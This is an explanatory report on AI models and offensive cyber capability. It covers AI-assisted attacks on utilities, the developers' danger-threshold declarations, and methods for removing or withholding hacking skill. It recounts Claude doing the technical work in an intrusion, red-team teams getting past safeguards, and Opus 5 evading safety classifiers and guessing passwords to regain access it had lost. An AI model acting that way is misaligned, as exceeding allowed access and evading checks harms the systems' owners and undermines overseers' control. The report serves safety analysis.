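Some laboratories have realistic places to practise attacks on industrial systems. Anthropic describes work with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which operates a model water treatment plant for the US government. Researchers there gave Claude a set of prepared tools and had it emulate attacks on the plant. The laboratory estimates that this cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. It is hard to tell how much Claude could have done without the prepared tools. Still,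 a developer with access to a few such plants could train an AI model on industrial attacks in a way that most criminals can't.

The remaining obstacle is equipment that no command can change, such as an overflow pipe or a valve that an operator can close by hand. Better coding doesn't remove these safeguards, so an attacker would have to find a site that lacks them or mislead the operators for long enough that nobody uses them. Booz Allen's test suggests that misleading operators is easier, since the models could change what appeared on the control-room screens.

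These obstacles may also determine who gains most from AI. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that machine-learning models of an industrial process would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not make weaker attackers more capable. General-purpose language models, which the prediction did not cover, have since begun to help less expert attackers too, at least with the early steps.

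### Attacks on utilities in 2026

The best-documented case began in January 2026 at a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. An unknown attacker had already compromised several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program for moving through the victims' networks.

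The attacker showed no prior interest in industrial systems. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial one, identified its purpose, and rated it a valuable target. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

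Claude recognised the industrial system at the pumping station but could not get past a single password screen. It failed at gaining access, the step that depends most on coding skill, even though it could write thousands of lines of attack code. Dragos concluded that the models of the time brought no new industrial capabilities but made such systems easier for intruders to find. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water industry's security-sharing body, WaterISAC, likewise says AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". Both judgements predate GPT-6 Cyber, which found new flaws in industrial software if Lee's account is right.

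In August, US agencies described a second campaign, in which unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against internet-connected Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies called it an "active threat" but described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, which falls short of a confirmed physical effect. They also said AI was greatly reducing the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

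Other attacks did cause physical disruption. By mid-October, attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. That is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because investigators often can't tell who or what wrote an attacker's code. They know about Claude's role in Monterrey because the security firm Gambit recovered many of the attacker's materials.

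## Which crossed its danger threshold first, hacking skill or research skill?

Hacking skill crossed first, according to the dates developers have published. OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating for hacking on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research. But these dates are weak evidence about which ability arrived first, because the companies set the two thresholds at different levels and declared some crossings before they had firm evidence.

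### What the developers declared, and when

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models separately for hacking and for "AI self-improvement", its name for AI research. Both categories have a High level and a more serious Critical level. In the policy's April 2025 version, a model rates High for research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated research. One sign of it would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months.

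OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. In the model's system card, OpenAI judged it to be below High for research. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking.

OpenAI was still far from fully automated research at that point. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time. High for research is a much lower standard than full automation, so these figures don't settle whether Astra had reached it.

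Anthropic's research threshold is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Rodriguez explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The nearest equivalent for hacking is its decision in April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public.

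| Date in 2026 | Developer | Ability | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Precaution |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Hacking | Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Anthropic's tests |
| August | Anthropic | Research | Threshold not met | Speed-up "less than a factor of 2" |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Hacking | GPT-6 Astra rated Critical | OpenAI's assessment |
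| 9 November | Anthropic | Research | Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold | Uncertain, according to Anthropic |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Research | Threshold met | Expected future models and rate of progress |

If we accept Anthropic's dates, hacking skill crossed its threshold about seven months before research skill did. Hacking skill also came first at OpenAI's Critical level, but we can't measure the gap until OpenAI's research skill reaches that level.

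### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to check its August claim that it had not yet met the research threshold. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From mid-August to late October, METR studied test scores, data on training methods and computing power, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

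The main public evidence is a trend line fitted to Anthropic's test scores. METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index rose before and after October 2025, including three internal models that are better than any Anthropic has released. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So in the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

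METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though the faster rate alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR thinks other causes also played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share was probably smaller then. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

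Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

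The philosopher Toby Ord explains the test scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose a company normally gains 12 points a year on some index, and one big run adds an extra 6. That year's gain is 18 points, 1.5 times the usual, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. When Ord allows for such a jump, he gets an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.4.

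The best reply to Ord is based on the internal models. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out because they continue the steeper line. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part of it that Anthropic didn't redact. This may well be true, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see.

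Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against its rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the 80% figure is too high.

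Staff opinions add little evidence here. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast, unless most of the extra work contributes little to progress.

OpenAI's survey used a better question, asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The two surveys cover different companies and models, but people seem to give much lower estimates of the benefit when they have to imagine giving something up for it.

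### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had said in August that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez points out that when METR ran Anthropic's private numbers, the speed-up came out at 1.97, only just below that.

Much depends on whose contribution counts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to

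1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times the old rate, which is short of 2. The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's share was enough by itself. That is within METR's interval, so the data can't rule it out. On Ord's figure of 1.4, AI alone would have raised the pace by only about a third.

Anthropic's position changed within days. On 2 November, it warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it didn't think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

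As Zinner notes, these statements can all be true, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, explains that Anthropic's policy lets the company act on an acceleration that it only anticipates. 10 November is therefore the date of a forecast. The ability itself may have arrived earlier, as Cotra believes, or may not have arrived yet.

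Anthropic has at least acted as if the threshold matters. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting it work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei doesn't think today's AI could build its successor without people, but says this may change soon.

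METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier judgements, finding in a May review that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which METR now believes is happening. Anthropic staff told METR's researchers that most of the acceleration comes from AI helping people rather than working alone.

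### Why research judgement lags behind coding

Anthropic's figures show a large gap between coding and research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems, but in August 2026 it led only 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That share was up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason to be careful with the exact number.

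Writing more code also speeds up research less than it might seem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. He assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

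In a simple model, an 8-fold increase in code can raise research output only 2-fold, because judgement limits how fast the research can go. Suppose output depends on code and judgement, and code has a weight of *s* between 0 and 1. If code increases 8-fold and judgement stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8 to the power *s*. That factor is 2 when *s* is one third and about 2.8 when *s* is one half.

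METR tested judgement more directly in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment et al.), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, but models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

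Designing a useful test is a good example of research judgement. Automated checks can't show whether a test that runs was worth building. The designer has to guess what future models will be able to do, think of ways they might cheat, and decide whether the result would change anyone's mind.

The difference probably comes from the slow feedback on research decisions, which gives developers little to train on. Even when a result arrives, it may be hard to interpret. Suppose a team changes its training data, its learning schedule and the shape of its network, and after two months of training the next model is better than expected. The team doesn't know which of the three changes helped. It could test each change separately on small models, but some changes that help a small model don't help a large one.

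METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on research work that has a clear score. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help with engineering, but it can't show whether they help people choose what to work on, because METR had already chosen the task.

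OpenAI's figures complicate a simple division between coding and judgement.

| Research task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest score is for programming. The code involved has to work with large, unusual systems, and an agent may have no quick way to find out whether it will still work under heavy use. So agents can excel at programming contests but be poor at some of the programming an AI company needs. OpenAI did not have a superhuman coder by October, at least for this kind of work.

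Naam thinks this difference between benchmarks and real work undermines most forecasts of automated research. Using OpenAI's data, adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, he estimates that the company's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. He also finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

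Judging by his figures, the agents seem unreliable even on short tasks, which matters much more in research than in hacking. An attacker who succeeds 20% of the time and can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting in at least once. Failed attempts may alert a defender, but the attacker knows immediately when one has worked. A researcher who gets ten results from an agent that is right 20% of the time still has to find the two or so that are right, which may take longer than doing the work without AI.

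A plausible order for *superhuman* ability is therefore coding, then hacking, then research. Coding has the clearest feedback and the most training data. Hacking builds on coding, and exploits also give clear feedback, but an attacker needs other skills, such as staying hidden, that are harder to practise. Research depends most on slow and ambiguous results.

The order in which these skills become *dangerous* can be different. A month after OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, its agents were failing three-quarters of the tasks that involved code for running models. An AI can be a dangerous hacker without being a superhuman coder, because an attacker can choose the easiest target and discard every failed attempt.

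### What the order of crossing can show

The date a model crosses a threshold depends on how high the company set it. OpenAI's Critical level for research includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Anthropic would still be far from crossing if it used OpenAI's figure. With a threshold of 1.5, it would have crossed by September, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The hacking thresholds measure which systems a model can break into, so there is no common scale for judging whether breaking into a hardened system is harder than doubling the pace of research.

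The dates also depend on how cautious companies are. OpenAI's first High rating for hacking and Anthropic's November announcement both came before there was clear proof. If companies are more cautious about hacking because a single attack can do visible damage, they will declare the hacking threshold crossed earlier, even when models gain both abilities at the same time. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets, so even a Critical rating may overstate what a model can do against the best defences.

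Companies have other reasons to announce a crossing earlier or later. Anthropic announced its crossing in a prospectus, where it has legal reasons to disclose risks early. Declaring a threshold met may also require a developer to slow down its own work, which gives it a reason to wait.

METR's assessment suggests the order could even be reversed. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, four months before OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking and six months before Mythos Preview. If Anthropic was already improving its models nearly twice as fast by the end of 2025, research acceleration came before any of the hacking dates. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role at that stage, and a single trend line through a year of scores can't show when AI's own contribution became large.

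Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. These tasks include much of research but few hacking tests, so testers are likely to notice a dangerous level of hacking skill sooner than an equally dangerous level of research skill.

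## Can a model be made that programs well and hacks badly?

If hacking skill becomes dangerous before research skill does, a developer that wants an AI researcher has a good reason to build one that can't hack. No one has publicly demonstrated such a model yet. Among the best models, Claude Opus 5 comes closest. It matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 at AI research and builds far fewer exploits, but it still hacks well enough to take over a simulated company network. Researchers have removed knowledge of computer security more thoroughly from small models, but they haven't shown that those models program well or can no longer hack.

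A developer can remove a model's hacking ability or withhold it. After removal, the model can't hack no matter who runs it, whereas a withheld ability is still in the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of removal, preventing an ability from developing during pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and taking it out afterwards. Only removal could refute the strong version of bundling, the claim that nobody could build an AI that can program well but can't hack.

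### Leaving hacking out of the training data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning an ability is to filter its training data. The developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over all of the data, removes whatever concerns hacking, and trains the model on the rest.

Deciding what to drop from the training data is hard because a long programming tutorial may include one paragraph on how attackers exploit a common mistake. Dropping the whole tutorial would also lose its good programming lessons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents, so the paragraph can be removed and the rest of the tutorial kept. The paper tested this by filtering out medical content. The largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power,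 and filtering worked better on larger models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, included cybersecurity among the fields they removed. They trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, scientific papers and program code, plus a little material from four restricted fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each filtered model saw at most one of the four. To measure the effect, they compared it with a model that had seen everything:

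compute ratio = training steps the full-data model needed to do equally well ÷ training steps in its whole run

A ratio of 0.4 on security text would mean that the filtered model predicts it only as well as the full-data model did 40% of the way through its training. On general material, the filtered models averaged 0.99, so filtering set them back by about 1% of training. They did much worse on the fields removed from their training data, and this difference widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

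A model can still do fairly well on material left out of its training. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, because most of what it needed was in the other stories. Filtering removes only the knowledge specific to the missing material. Roland and colleagues suspect that this knowledge matters more in larger models, which would explain why filtering works better as models get larger.

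Whether filtering can remove hacking skill depends on how much of that skill is separate from ordinary programming. The security material in this experiment was about 40 million tokens of research papers, and the score measures how well a model predicts the text of such papers, not whether it can break into a system. The filtered models were also still trained on nearly all the ordinary program code. If hacking is mostly debugging with a different aim, a model trained without any security papers could still have most of the skill. Roland and colleagues accept this limit and warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap a lot.

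### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of the unwanted material and adjusts the model until it does badly on them, usually while training it on other material so that it doesn't get worse at everything else.

The effects of unlearning often don't last. One method that Roland and colleagues tested makes the model as unsure as possible about the next word of a restricted text. It seemed to work well until they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 512 passages from the removed field, and most of the lost performance came back. Those passages contained about half a million tokens, little more than 1% of the security text in the original training data. Models that had never seen the material regained much less performance after the same fine-tuning, although the researchers expect partial recovery even in these models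 with much more data.

Much of the earlier research used WMDP, a 2024 collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. *AGT^AO* (2026) still uses its hacking questions, on a 7-billion-parameter model. One example concerns an old Windows format for storing passwords, which Windows doesn't use for passwords above a certain length. The model produced garbled text or revealed this fact after some of the older unlearning methods, but politely declined to answer after the paper's new method.

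A model's refusal looks the same whether the relevant knowledge is gone or only hidden. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore distinguishes between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal traces of the knowledge behind it, and removing that knowledge. According to the survey, one common method, which runs the usual training step in reverse, leaves those traces largely intact. Low scores on factual questions, such as how passwords are stored, are also weak evidence about hacking ability, because building an exploit takes much more than knowing such facts.

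*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers a partial remedy. The developer first applies unlearning, then trains a new, blank network to imitate the treated model's answers. The new network learns the treated model's behavior but little of the knowledge that remains hidden in it. In tests on languages, arithmetic and knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, the new networks relearned the removed abilities about as slowly as models trained from scratch on filtered data. The method costs much less than retraining on filtered data, but still requires training a second network.

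### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model learn about hacking but controls where in the network the knowledge ends up. Roland and colleagues call their version GRAM. It works as follows:

1. They add small extra modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted field.
2. When the model reads ordinary text, only the shared network learns, apart from one batch in five, in which a randomly chosen module is also switched on. This teaches the shared network to work with or without the modules.
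3. When the model reads security text, the security module always learns from it, and the shared network learns from it only half the time.
4. After training, they delete the security module, and most of what the model learned only from security text goes with it.

The result came close to filtering, both in what the model lost and in how well the loss survived fine-tuning. GRAM also requires much less training if a developer wants several versions of a model. Filtering takes a separate training run for each version, while GRAM takes one run, after which the developer can switch the four modules on or off in any of 16 combinations.

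GRAM has a clear advantage over filtering when some of the training data is unlabelled. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, filtering let most of the restricted knowledge through, and its compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.85. GRAM's was 0.60, because once a module has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to train that module too. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage with a related method, which they used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge.

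Labels for hacking are probably often missing or wrong. A programmer who fixes a memory error may describe it as a crash, without knowing that an attacker could have used it. Public code contains many such fixes, and a model can learn from each what a usable flaw looks like. Labels also can't help much when a model learns both programming and hacking from the same lines of code.

### Steering later training away from hacking

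Anthropic has tried a simpler approach on its full-size models, which is to leave hacking contests and exploit writing out of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The training can still include thousands of ordinary bugs to fix. The model then gets no direct practice at turning a crash into control of a program, though it keeps what it read about security and what it learns from debugging.

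Anthropic made the first reported attempt to go further with Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning it tried to lower them while leaving other skills alone. Anthropic didn't describe its method or report a measured effect in the announcement.

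The results are consistent with success. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. Its hacking ability was about the same as its predecessor's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a reading of the model's system card. Opus 4.6 had built two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.7 built working exploits in 1.2% of 250 attempts, or three, according to Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8.

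Coding improved, while exploit building hardly did. But the effort to limit hacking ability may not explain the difference, because Anthropic didn't publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it, and Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them before any such effort. Opus 4.7 could also still reproduce 73.1% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark from a short description of each, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Any reduction from the experiment was therefore in exploit building.

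The next two models in the line, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are more informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says the company intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. The Opus 5 system card compares both with Mythos 5, with safeguards switched off.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, about 830 entry points | At least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
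| OSS-Fuzz, same entry points | Full control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox engine, 250 attempts | Working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, 410 attempts | Running code of the model's choosing | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, 9 scenarios | Completing a multi-stage attack | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws as well as Mythos 5 does but builds only about 60% as many working Firefox exploits. Anthropic judges the two models comparable at AI research. Opus 5 scored higher on three of six automated research tasks and lower on the other three. On the harder of two tasks in speeding up language model training, it averaged a speed-up of 14.2 times, against 8.4 for Mythos 5. Two models at about the same research level can therefore differ a good deal in exploit building, which is evidence against a tight link between the two skills.

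Avoiding cyber training may not have caused the difference. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either. If that was also true of Mythos 5, something else must explain why it builds more exploits than Opus 5. Opus 5 may just be a smaller model, since it costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that avoiding cyber training is not enough to keep hacking skill low. Anthropic did not deliberately train either model on cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits at six times the rate of Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the increase to general gains in capability. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 averaged 10.1 of the 16 capabilities per attempt, slightly more than the 9.9 that Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview. Within four months, Opus 5 had therefore matched, on that test, the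 model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking skill.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if customers and regulators see Opus 5 as the safer product. AISI independently tested an early version and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks. It finished "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get through without building difficult new exploits, the one skill at which Opus 5 is clearly weaker. Many real intrusions don't require that skill either.

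### Withholding the ability

At present, restricting access to a model's hacking skills works better than removing them, at least against ordinary users. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers to block those it might still answer, and give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 work in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that resembles hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, taking the probe's result into account. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 by default.

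The system card for Opus 4.8 shows how much difference such measures make.

| Model | CyberGym, safeguards off | CyberGym, safeguards on | Firefox exploits, safeguards off | Firefox exploits, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0% |

No removal experiment has reduced performance on real hacking tasks nearly this much. Withholding answers also leaves the model's programming skill intact, although users lose some legitimate answers. Anthropic expects its classifiers to interrupt Opus 5 about 85% less often than Fable 5, mainly because it now lets every user look for flaws in source code, which programmers need to do to make their own software safe. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code an attacker often doesn't have. The overlap between programming and hacking therefore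 complicates withholding as well as removal, but a classifier can use the context of a request to decide whether to block it, and Anthropic can change what gets blocked without retraining the model.

The safeguards have held up reasonably well in tests. One outside team spent about 100 hours trying to get Opus 5 to carry out a set of harmful hacking tasks and succeeded with one, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Two other firms succeeded with none. Anthropic still says it doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

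The clearest example of withholding is Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is generally available, according to the company's statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to members of its trusted access programmes, with safeguards adapted to work in security and the life sciences. Anyone who uses Fable 5.1 to fix a web page is using a model that can build browser exploits. Withholding also lets a developer sell a model much sooner. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of that kind.

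OpenAI also has tiers of access, through a programme called Daybreak. Its specialised cyber models have looser safeguards and somewhat more skill, but its general models already have most of that skill.

### The ability stays inside the developer

Withholding the ability doesn't make the model safer where AI research takes place, because the developer has the whole model as well as versions without safeguards. Anthropic's system cards mention a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 that has no safeguards, and Anthropic uses a model of this kind to simulate an attacker when it tests its classifiers. A thief who copied the model would also get the ability without the filters, because the filters run as separate programs.

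Research agents are the harder case. A developer can run the same classifiers on them, and Anthropic evidently runs some, because its monitoring of internal use occasionally caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers and other restrictions to finish a user's task, as Mythos 5.1 also did. In one case, an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A filter that looks for malicious requests may miss this behavior, because the user's request was innocent.

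A deletable module would be more useful here than a filter. If GRAM worked on hacking at full scale, a developer could delete the module from the copies of the model that do research and keep it in the copies that look for flaws in the company's own systems. The research agents would then lack the skill, however they interpreted their task. The company would still have the complete model but would run far fewer copies of it.

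### Has anyone really tried?

A defender of "AI research first" can reply that these results only show what companies have chosen to do, and that nobody has seriously tried to build a narrow research model. This is partly right. Customers pay for general models, and many of them want help with security, which is why Anthropic loosened its limits on finding flaws in source code. A separate research model would need its own training run, and Roland and colleagues expect that some developers would rather avoid the complexity of a method like theirs. Avoiding cyber tasks is also a mild measure. In its account of how it trained Opus 5, Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering the data but not removing security material.

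But a developer doesn't have to sell its research model, which weakens the commercial argument. A company that expects AI to double its pace of research could justify a model for internal use alone. If filtering adds about 1% to training, as it did in the small models, that is a small burden compared with Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next frontier model. Companies may be holding back because they doubt that filtering would work.

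There is reason to doubt that a model can program well and hack badly. Hacking and AI research both require debugging and low-level programming, so a model that can't do these is a poor researcher. The rise in exploit-building ability from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that general improvement makes a model better at building exploits even when the developer gives it no practice. Developers might still be able to keep a model weak at the parts of hacking that research doesn't use, such as hiding from a security team.

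To test this fairly, a developer would train two models to the same level of research skill. One would get ordinary training. For the other, the developer would filter out security text, leave out all hacking tasks, confine what the model learned from any remaining security text to one module, and then delete that module. Both models would then try to build exploits for new flaws. If the second model failed at nearly all of them, the strong version of bundling would be false. If it did almost as well as the first, the case for narrow research models would be very weak.

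Even if a developer made a model that programs well and hacks badly, it might not stay that way. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, training on only a few hundred records of solved contests improved a model's hacking, and preparing such records and training on them is ordinary AI research. A model that excels at that work could train a copy of itself to hack, either on its own initiative or because someone who had stolen it told it to. The developer would therefore have to control what the model trains as well as what it has learned.

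## Is the bundled skill an advantage when defenders have it too?

Hacking skill gives an attacker power only where it exceeds what defenders can do, and defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws far more than getting fixes installed. Attackers benefit from the delay between the two. A developer whose unreleased model is some months ahead of everyone else's has the biggest advantage.

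Bostrom's definition of a superpower already takes defenders' abilities into account, which suggests an objection to the bundling argument. Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made Mythos Preview much better at exploiting vulnerabilities also made it much better at patching them. If both sides have such models, defenders could fix each flaw before anyone used it, and an AI that can both do research and hack would find few flaws left to exploit.

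### The patching race

Suppose a program that hospitals use to view X-rays has a flaw that lets outsiders read patients' files. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and release a new version, and then every hospital has to install it. An attacker who finds the same flaw only has to build an exploit, which will work on any hospital that hasn't installed the fix.

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 shows how fast the early steps can go. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code and runs in Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Within 12 hours, agents had reported 2,308 possible flaws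 in that code. Other agents then reproduced 1,724 of these on test machines in 30 hours.

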